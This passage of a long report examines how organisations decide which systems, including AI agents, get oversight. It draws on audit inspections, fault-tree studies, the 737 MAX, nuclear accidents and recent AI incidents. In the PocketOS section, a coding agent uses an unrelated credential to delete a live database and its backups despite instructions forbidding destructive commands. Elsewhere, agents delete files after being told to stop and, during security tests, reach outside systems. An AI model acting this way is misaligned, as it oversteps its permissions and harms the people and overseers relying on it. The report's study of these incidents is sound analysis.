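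One of the most common faults was failing to identify and test controls that addressed the risk of a material misstatement. Other faults occurred after the auditor had chosen a control. For example, auditors accepted managers' monthly reviews of the figures without testing the reviews properly, or relied on computer reports without checking the data in them. The PCAOB criticised how auditors had used the top-down method rather than the method itself. It listed "improper application of the top-down approach" as one possible cause of the faults, along with staff cuts, heavy workloads, poor training and poor communication with computer specialists.

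Later results are not comparable with the 15% because they cover audits of accounts as well as controls. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) puts the share of audits with serious deficiencies at 46% in 2023 and an estimated 39% in 2024. A serious deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. The Big Four's share was lower, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the Big Four's share fell to 8% in the 2025 inspections, while BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, had 34% and 33%.

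The fall to 8% may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate between 14% and 17%, and puts the odds of such a large one-year improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The post raises the possibility that the PCAOB became more lenient after the SEC replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget, but describes this as speculation because the process is confidential. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

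The reports on individual firms separately identify cases where the auditor did not test any control for some risk to a significant account or relevant assertion, a failure close to a scoping error. The table combines figures from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, all published in 2026.

| Audits in which the firm tested no control for such a risk | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
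|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| KPMG | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| PwC | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three firms | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| All seriously deficient audits at the three firms | 37 | 32 | 17 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of seriously deficient audits nearly halved, but the number with this failure stayed the same, so their share rose from a quarter to almost half. The numbers are small, and the PCAOB warns that it chooses a different mix of audits each year. Still, there is no sign that auditors got better at deciding what to test.

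In one of the audits, Deloitte examined revenue, usually the first account an auditor considers, but tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that certain business units used to record it. The 2024 staff update describes a similar case in which an auditor misjudged the risk in part of the valuation of a company's investments and so tested no controls over that part. An organisation could make the same mistake with AI agents by correctly identifying its payment system as dangerous but overlooking the agent that updates the price list.

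### Faults in parts that seemed minor

Inspectors review only part of each audit, and they mostly choose audits and accounts they consider risky. If an auditor wrongly treats an account as minor, an inspector who judges risk the same way may skip it too.

The PCAOB also selects some audits at random, which provides a partial check on its selection by risk. In 2024, about 19% of the randomly selected audits were seriously deficient, compared with 37% of those that inspectors chose by risk, which suggests that the inspectors' judgement was working. In 2023, however, the figures were 39% and 40%, so choosing by risk was hardly better than choosing at random.

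Inspectors seldom review some parts of an audit, often because the work there is simpler and more routine. Of those they checked, they found deficiencies in 14% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, mostly in accruals, debt, equity and expenses. Not all of these areas were low-risk, but the results are a reason not to assume that areas that get little attention are sound.

The Center for Audit Quality stresses that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong. In the 17 deficient audits at Deloitte, KPMG and PwC in 2025, the inspections led to no restatements or revised opinions on controls. That is only partly reassuring, because inspectors work from the auditor's files and cannot examine the company's own books. One PwC client in that year's inspection did restate its accounts and report a material weakness, for reasons unrelated to the inspectors' review.

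Small entries can also add up to a large fraud. Chiu and Chou mention that critics associate risk-based auditing with the failures at WorldCom and HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals across the United States. In a 2003 complaint, the SEC alleged that HealthSouth's accountants knew the auditors did not question additions to a facility's assets below a certain amount, and kept their false entries below it. With a limit of $5,000, for example, 200,000 such entries could hide almost $1 billion. Such a limit works well against honest mistakes but protects much less against people who know what it is.

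WorldCom, a telephone company, is a weaker example of trouble in a minor area, because its fraud involved some of its largest costs. It inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars in fees to other networks as long-term assets instead of expenses. Nobody starting from the accounts should have considered those fees minor. The company's internal auditors uncovered the fraud in 2002, after its outside auditors missed it. Both frauds began before the PCAOB had any standard for control audits, so they show the danger of misjudging risk but not how well the current rules work.

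### The missing figure

None of these studies measures how often the missed weakness lay outside the auditor's chosen scope. Suppose the kitchen-equipment company from the earlier example has to restate because a manager invented sales at one of its showrooms. The auditor may have left the showroom out of the audit, included it but tested no control over its sales, tested the right control badly, or found the weakness and wrongly decided that it was not material. All four would appear in Chiu and Chou's data as a clean report followed by a restatement. Only leaving the showroom out would clearly be the kind of miss that matters for deciding which AI agents to watch.

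The inspection figures are a closer measure, but they count audits with inadequate work rather than weaknesses that caused an error. They also provide little information about accounts and business units that neither the auditor nor the inspector examined.

To measure scoping errors, someone would have to trace the error in each of a large number of restatements to the account and unit where it began, then check whether the auditor's plan had included both. Researchers can find the restatements in public records, but the plans are in auditors' confidential files. The PCAOB can see those files and could publish the totals without naming any company. Without such a count, it is unclear whether scoping accounts for most of the missed weaknesses or very few.

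## What have hazard analyses in other industries missed?

Psychologists have come closer than audit researchers to measuring scoping errors. They removed causes from a fault tree and tested whether people allowed for the missing ones. In Europe, seven teams analysed the same chemical plant, and their results show how much experts can differ. After aircraft and nuclear accidents, investigators have also reviewed the earlier safety analyses for omissions.

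### Causes removed from a fault tree

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Other groups saw a tree with only three of the six named branches. The researchers told all the students in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

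To allow for the missing branches, students needed to add those branches' share to "all other problems", but few came close. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
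| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to start to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those branches were missing, the share attributed to "other" rose by only 6.2 percentage points, about a sixth of what it should have. Students attributed the rest of that 39% mostly to the battery and the fuel system. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars failed to start less often overall. An incomplete list can therefore hide particular causes and make the overall danger look smaller.

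Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. By their figures, the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The groups were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though even they did not adjust fully.

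*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three of the reasons psychologists have proposed for the effect. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That trust would be partly sensible, since experts usually do list the main causes, but it would make people less likely to look for what an official-looking list lacks.

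An "other risks" line on a form is therefore weak protection against omissions. If a hospital's list of dangerous agents left out the help-desk agent, a manager checking the list would probably judge it nearly complete. But the experiment tested people who spent a short time judging somebody else's diagram, whereas professional analysts build their own, with plans of the plant and time to ask questions.

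### Seven teams and one chemical plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams did that for a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

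Some teams worked down from an accident to its causes, some worked up from the failure of individual parts, and some went through the plant area by area with checklists. Their lists of scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams found the most important hazards. This is encouraging for top-down scoping, which depends more on finding paths to harm than on knowing their probabilities. However, the comparison would not have revealed a hazard that all seven teams missed, and the project did not examine human and managerial factors in detail.

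Estimates of how often accidents would happen differed far more. Six of the teams calculated yearly frequencies for the same accidents, then repeated the work after agreeing on basic facts, such as how many trucks arrived each year.

| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | After agreeing on basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
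| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about the pipe arose because one team had analysed 10 metres of it and others up to 900 metres. For the truck's tank, the spread grew even after the teams agreed on the facts.

One team divided the accident involving the truck's unloading arm into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. The team found published failure rates only for the first cause and had to guess the other three, which dominated its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may well have been too high. But a team that relied only on published rates for broken arms could have left out accidents caused by a driver pulling away too soon.

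The teams also disagreed about what they were estimating. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once, while others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the surrounding concrete wall held. Estimates of how far away the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. The teams that assumed the wall would hold had counted a safeguard while defining the hazard. Auditors avoid this by starting from inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards are counted.

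The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would need instead of calculating frequencies, and its ranking was very different. The other six teams all considered a burst truck tank the least likely accident, but the seventh put it among the most likely because one or two failures would be enough to cause it. It put a broken ship-unloading arm among the least likely, while four of the others ranked that accident first. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the number of barriers means little without a judgement of how strong they are. The same applies to the minimal cut sets of an AI agent, since a path with two events may be more likely than a path with one.

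Experts also tend to underestimate their own uncertainty. In an earlier European exercise on system reliability, each team's margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, and none of the seven ranges did. If the ranges had been wide enough and the errors unrelated, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

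These differences would matter to a town planner who wanted to keep houses outside the area where a burst pressurised tank could kill people. One team's results would put the boundary at 570 metres and another's at 3,800. The six teams that estimated frequencies did agree on which accident was least likely, and mostly on which were most likely. An organisation can therefore trust a ranking of dangers more than the numbers behind it.

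### The 737 MAX and a function that grew

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A new software function on the plane, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS activated on two flights that crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

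Boeing analysed MCAS before the crashes but classified it as less dangerous than it was. When the company later made the function more powerful, it did not fully reconsider that classification.

Boeing first intended MCAS for steep turns at high speed. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure. Boeing's rating for unwanted activation depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that certain failures count as "catastrophic" if pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter them. Boeing decided that pilots would take four seconds or less, which helped put unwanted activation in the less severe "major" category.

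Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. In that time, MCAS would move the stabiliser by just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know what fault to expect. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. In Boeing's own simulator trials, one pilot had reacted more slowly than another, and the faster one thought the problem needed more analysis. Boeing did not tell the FAA about these trials.

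The analysis also relied on MCAS rarely mattering. For an MCAS failure rated "hazardous", the probability limit was 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the plane would be in the relevant range of flight conditions. The system could then meet the limit even if its own failure probability was 1 in 10,000. The guidance gives the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing test flights, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review considered Boeing's use of it unusual.

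The way Boeing described MCAS also affected how closely others examined it. In 2013, some Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes their plan to present it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf approved the plan. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it new. Both accounts can be true, because the FAA could have known that MCAS existed without knowing what it could do.

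During test flights in 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down and extended it to lower speeds to help prevent a stall. *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the added power. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. According to Aviation Week, Boeing also failed to repeat its safety assessments for the expanded function, so the assumptions about rare use and quick reactions came from an earlier, weaker version.

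The FAA's procedure made this mistake easier to make. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes the government's inspector general saying that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a significant change, so the FAA did not focus on it. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* notes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the rule for modified aircraft worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects.

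The FAA also had few people to question Boeing's judgement. Its office for overseeing the company had 24 engineers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure". The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's main control for raising the nose. Hindsight makes that judgement easier, but it relies on information Boeing had before the two crashes.

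An organisation could repeat both errors with an AI agent. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent can at first only move appointments, so managers put it under light oversight. A year later, an update lets it cancel prescriptions linked to missed appointments. If the team calls this an improvement to scheduling, perhaps nobody will trace how it could leave a patient without medicine.

### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island and Fukushima

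The Reactor Safety Study, which US regulators published in 1975, was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents with fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts from a fault and branches into its possible consequences. The study examined two reactors of different designs and estimated the probability that a core would melt.

In 1978 a review group, the Lewis Committee, praised the study's advances but criticised its margins of error. Slovic and colleagues quote the committee as "certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. It blamed poor data, weak statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty.

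The next year, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had covered this general type of accident and found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. But the reactor at Three Mile Island had a different design from the two in the study, and its operators repeatedly took the wrong action because they misunderstood what was happening, rather than just failing to follow a procedure. Slovic and colleagues attribute these errors to inadequate training and a badly designed control room. Fault trees usually leave out errors of this kind.

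A different scoping step failed at Fukushima. By the 1980s, analysts routinely included a factor in their calculations for similar parts failing together. The factor suited causes such as a manufacturing defect in two pumps of the same type, but it did not cover a flood that disabled pumps, generators and switchboards of every type in the same basement. Analysts often assessed floods separately, or excluded them because the site's defences were supposed to keep water out.

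A 1975 fire was an early warning of how much one event could destroy. It damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The systems were meant to be independent, but their electrical cables ran close together.

The defences at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The tsunami that struck in March 2011 was more than twice as high. It flooded most of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it treated the result as tentative and had not raised the defences.

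If the analysts had started from a loss of all power for cooling and asked what the generators had in common, they would have identified the basement. They stopped too early because the sea wall made the next step seem impossible, so in effect they were already relying on a safeguard when they decided what to examine.

### Dangers that the analyses did find

Analyses with these failures could still be useful. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks when most safety work concerned large ones. The Lewis Committee complained that regulators had not changed their priorities to match. If regulators had done so, they might have paid more attention to the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island.

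The study also found that a complete loss of electrical power could be an important part of the risk at one of its two reactors. Later research supported this, and in 1988 US regulators required every nuclear plant to be able to withstand such a loss for a set period. A complete loss of power destroyed the reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The method had therefore identified the dangerous state, but the Japanese analysis missed one of the ways to reach it.

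Some evidence also supports choosing what to inspect by risk. This approach clearly helped US audit inspectors in 2024 but hardly helped them in 2023. These results justify concentrating on the apparent dangers while keeping some checks elsewhere.

### Would another method have found more?

The 737 MAX seems at first to support Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than older methods. A false reading from a single sensor could set off MCAS, and the software would work as designed. An STPA analyst would soon write down "MCAS pushes the nose down when the plane is not close to a stall". The analyst would also have to consider what the pilots knew and how they could respond.

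But a fault tree can include a faulty sensor, and Boeing did consider unwanted activation. It wrongly assumed that pilots would correct the problem in four seconds. An STPA analyst who accepted the same assumption could have reached the same conclusion about the failure's severity. If the analyst's control diagram showed MCAS as a small part of speed trim, and nobody redrew it in 2016, the analysis would have described an outdated design.

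Older methods can also help an organisation decide which danger to deal with first. A fault tree, for example, gives probabilities, and the chemical teams could agree on much of their ranking because six of them had estimated frequencies. STPA provides no such estimates, so an analyst with 200 unsafe commands needs another way to rank them.

Combining a method that works down from hazards with one that works up from individual failures is probably more valuable than choosing the best single method. For the redesigned MCAS, an expert board asked Boeing to explain how its hazard assessments for the whole plane and for each system fitted together, and how an analysis of individual failures verified them. The board accepted the explanation, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The chemical teams also combined several methods.

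### What analysts tend to leave out

In 1980, 31 years before the Fukushima nuclear accident, Slovic and colleagues listed common ways experts overlook or misjudge paths to disaster. One was overlooking a shared cause that can disable several safeguards at once, as the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant did.

The list also included people's responses to a system, not only their mistakes in an emergency. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they encourage people to build on the protected land. The floods that do come destroy more, and Slovic and colleagues report that the average yearly loss has become larger than it was before the dams. An automatic check on an agent could have a similar effect if staff saw that the check worked well and then gave the agent more to do or stopped reading the agent's output.

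Harm can also spread between parts that work properly on their own. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital flight controls. Nothing was wrong with the controls, so testing them alone would not have revealed the danger. Similarly, the retailer's backup agent copied damaged records as instructed.

The 1980 list omits changes made after the analysis, but the 737 MAX is a strong reason to add them. They may matter more for AI agents than for aircraft, because a manager can give an agent a new permission in an afternoon, whereas changes to a plane's design take years.

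All these examples come from investigations of accidents, so they show that each omission can be disastrous but not how often analysts make it. They are also biased towards sudden events over gradual ones. Slovic and colleagues give the example of coal-fired power. People had long known that it led to accidents among miners, but were slow to discover the damage that the acid rain it caused was doing to forests and lakes. An agent that slightly corrupts a hospital's records every day could go unnoticed in the same way, because no single day's work would look like an accident.

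## Which serious AI incidents began in deployments that looked minor?

Incidents with AI agents seldom get the long official investigations that follow aircraft and nuclear accidents, so most of the evidence comes from the companies involved, their suppliers and journalists. They rarely report how closely anyone was supervising a deployment before it went wrong, so the best guide to how minor it looked is its assigned task. On that basis, two of the four incidents below clearly began in minor-looking deployments, and a third, the largest, probably passed through one. The fourth began in a deployment that looked obviously dangerous.

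### A routine task at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It looked for a credential that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so a single command destroyed both in nine seconds. The newest remaining copy was three months old.

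The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane wrote the account before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway later did recover it, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The harm was therefore about 30 hours of disruption, much less than the early headlines suggested.

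A manager rating this deployment by its task would have considered it low-risk, because the coding agent was working on test software. Counting safeguards would have lowered the rating further, because the agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the instructions it had broken. That reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But it does suggest that the instructions were in place and did not prevent the deletion.

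An analyst who started from the loss of the live database would have asked which credentials could delete it. The hypothetical furniture retailer found its forgotten storage key this way, and the real path was almost the same. But PocketOS had created the credential to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could do anything else. Railway (2026) has confirmed that it worked across the company's whole account. An analyst who found it in the files might well have taken it for a key that only managed domains and moved on. Finding such a path requires checking what a credential can do as well as what it is for.

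The weakness in the backups was easier to find. Anyone who asked whether one event could destroy both the live data and the backups could have found the answer in Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. This weakness would have mattered without any AI, since an employee with the same credential could have made the same mistake.

Another Railway customer had lost a database through the same command on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee explained that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, while customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. PocketOS could therefore have tested the safeguard on the website, found that it worked and wrongly concluded that any deletion was reversible. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway gave the command the same 48-hour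 delay after the PocketOS incident.

### A chat tool with keys to customer records

Drift is an AI chat tool from the sales software company Salesloft that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. According to TechRadar's *Salesloft breached to steal OAuth tokens for Salesforce data-theft attacks*, Drift could also copy conversations, sales leads and support cases into Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. It did this using access tokens, credentials that let one program into another without a password.

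In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

Top-down scoping would have caught the Drift incident more easily than any other incident here. A company ranking its systems one by one would probably have put Drift near the bottom, because the worst that most managers would expect from a website chat tool is an embarrassing answer. If the company had instead started with the theft of its customer records, it would have listed every credential that gave access to them, including Drift's token and any others its suppliers held.

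Catching the risk would have helped only if the company then chose the right kind of oversight. The attackers didn't need to make the chat tool misbehave, because the tokens gave them direct access to the records. A company that read the tool's conversations or approved its replies would have paid for heavy oversight and still lost its data. Because the path to harm ran through the tokens, only limiting them, or protecting them better where Salesloft stored them, would have made a difference.

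Investigators initially saw thefts only from Salesforce, but the attackers had also opened a small number of email accounts on 9 August through another Drift feature, according to Wiz, a cloud security company. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then told customers to treat the tokens for Drift's other connections as compromised too. A company that had traced only the link between Drift and Salesforce would have missed the route into its email.

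Only Salesloft, which held the tokens, or an outsider looking across the whole industry could have seen the full size of the risk. Suppose each of 700 customers had set its harm threshold at the exposure of 10,000 people's records and had given Drift access to 8,000. Each could reasonably have decided that its worst case was below the threshold, but a single theft at Salesloft would have exposed 5.6 million records.

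### An internal AI tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, suggested that the attackers got in through an engineer's laptop. A fuller report on 3 November stated that they had prepared for five months and had used one of the exchange's own AI tools.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers first compromised one engineer's computer in June, then a second engineer's after contacting that engineer in September. On 20 October, they used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the accounts that hold its cryptocurrency. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that authorises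 transfers out of those wallets.

Binance put the affected assets at $6.34 billion, and by 3 November it and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). That left the thieves with about $3.5 billion. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. It suspended withdrawals after the theft and did not announce that it had restored them until 26 November.

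Outsiders know little about what the AI tool was for or how closely anyone supervised it. Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) that Binance is withholding some technical details to avoid helping other attackers, and that an independent review of its findings is still pending. An internal tool for staff would probably have looked much less dangerous than the service that authorises transfers.

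An analyst starting from the theft would have begun with that service and asked who could control it. The wallet developers were among those who could, so the analyst would next have asked what could control their computers. The AI tool first appears at that step. Many analysts would have stopped at "a developer's credentials" and missed the tool, because up to that point the path involves only people with a good reason for their access.

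An old analysis might also have missed the tool. In late November, the exchange's co-CEO, Yi He, said that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports Yi He's view that overly broad access for AI tools may have contributed to the theft, though the technical cause is not yet established. If Yi He is right, a careful trace made in 2025 could have been correct at the time but wrong by the following October. Boeing's early analysis of its flight software became outdated in the same way.

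It is unclear how much the AI tool mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the tool was the only new element. The other steps relied on familiar methods and an overly broad permission, and he says "none of it required a model". Attackers who already controlled an engineer's computer might have reached the wallet developers another way. In that case, heavy oversight of the AI tool could have delayed them or given Binance nine days' warning, without blocking every route to the developers.

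Binance knew it had to protect its wallets and had put safeguards close to them. It had kept its departments separate under a strict security policy since an earlier breach in 2019. The attackers still used an internal tool several steps away from the wallets as part of their route.

### Tests that looked dangerous from the start

The four incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests are a good reason to keep paying attention to obviously dangerous agents. An organisation that had studied only the three incidents above might shift its attention to harmless-looking agents instead.

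An agent taking a cybersecurity test could obviously break into something, so a manager going down a list of deployments would have ranked it at or near the top based on its task alone. Bottom-up scoping would have worked well here and been quicker than tracing harm paths.

The problem was that Anthropic did not have a full list of the tests with internet access, as its incomplete first search for incidents showed. Even with a correct label, the company could still be wrong about what the agents could reach. Verifying the safety claim "no agent in a test can reach a computer outside the test" would have meant checking each connection, including those in tests built by an outside partner, where all four incidents occurred.

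This resembles cases in which financial auditors chose the right control but tested it badly. Better scoping does little for a deployment already under heavy oversight. This also means an organisation can't free up effort to watch minor deployments more closely by relaxing its checks on major ones.

### Sorting the causes

The table compares the four cases by five possible causes.

| Cause | PocketOS | Salesloft Drift | Binance | Anthropic's tests |
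|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the inventory | The company knew of the agent but not of the credential's powers | No sign | Unknown | The first search left out a group of tests |
| Reach beyond the task | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Shared component | Live data and backups shared one volume | One supplier held tokens for hundreds of companies | Possibly the AI tool | One partner built the tests in all four incidents |
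| Change after approval | No sign | No sign | Looser permissions, perhaps | No sign |
| Many small failures adding up | No | Only across companies | No | No |

Every column shows an agent that could reach more than its task required, partly because of how the cases were chosen. An agent that could reach only what its task required would have caused either no incident or one that doesn't belong in this section, because everybody already thought the agent dangerous.

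None of the four incidents depended on an agent unknown to the organisation. PocketOS was using its coding agent on purpose, and companies had installed Drift themselves. The organisations needed a list of credentials and of everything each credential gave access to. Most registers of agents don't contain this, so even a complete register with accurate task descriptions could miss the paths to harm in these incidents.

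Unregistered agents are still a problem, because nobody can trace a path through a system they don't know about. KPMG found that many companies struggle to tell their auditors where they use AI because they don't know about all of their systems, and US federal agencies have left AI tools off their published lists. Neither finding measures what share of agents is missing. Managers are unlikely to give a reliable count of agents they don't know about, so measuring that share would require searching an organisation's network and accounts for agents and comparing the results with its register.

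A strict definition of "agent" can also leave gaps in a register. ChapsVision's survey found that far more organisations say they have agents than have them in the strict sense, so many registers would be empty under the strict definition. That definition might exclude a chat tool like Drift, which answers visitors and copies their details into a database. Yet Drift's tokens gave access to customer records at hundreds of companies, so a register that excluded it would have left out one of the most dangerous entries. To find paths to harm, it is safer to register anything that holds a credential and decide later whether to call it an agent.

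The accumulation of many small failures has the least evidence of the causes, possibly because such harm rarely makes news. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor. In December 2025, for example, a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent, after the agent had deleted files despite an instruction to stop. Each complaint mattered mainly to one user, and only Cursor could count them. The clearest example inside a single organisation is the technology company whose agents paid 87 commissions larger than the profit on the deals, though that company may be invented.

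### How common are such incidents?

Public databases of AI incidents can't show which serious incidents began in deployments that looked minor. At least two of them include the PocketOS case. The AI Incident Database's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) is a news story filed under an entry for the incident, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry with an AI-generated summary. An older backup survived and Railway later recovered the missing data, but according to the OECD's summary, the agent deleted all of the backups and caused significant data loss. Someone adding up harm from entries like this would overstate the harm in the PocketOS case.

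These databases include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. PocketOS's customers noticed within a day because they couldn't do their work. If an agent copied records without disrupting anything, the incident might never appear in a database, and a company that watches an agent lightly is less likely to notice what it did. Segal points out that even an employee who knows their computer was compromised during a job interview may not want to tell their employer, though Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance.

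Surveys cover more incidents but in less detail. In the EMA survey, 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents act out of scope. That figure includes everything from editing the wrong document to deleting a database, so it can't be used as a rate of serious harm.

We can't tell which deployments are riskier from even a complete count of serious incidents unless we also know how many deployments caused none. Suppose a group of companies has 95,000 deployments under light oversight and 5,000 under heavy oversight, and ten serious incidents happen in a year. Six begin under light oversight, or about one per 15,800 deployments, and four begin under heavy oversight, or one per 1,250. Although most of the incidents began under light oversight, a deployment under heavy oversight would be almost 13 times as likely to cause one, so the companies would have been right to watch those deployments more closely.

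Now suppose that only one in five of the incidents under light oversight became known. The true number would be 30, and 24 of the 34 incidents would have left no public record. Deployments under heavy oversight would be only about 2.5 times as dangerous as the others, and scoping would look far less successful. Nobody has the figures to tell which of these two situations is closer to the truth.

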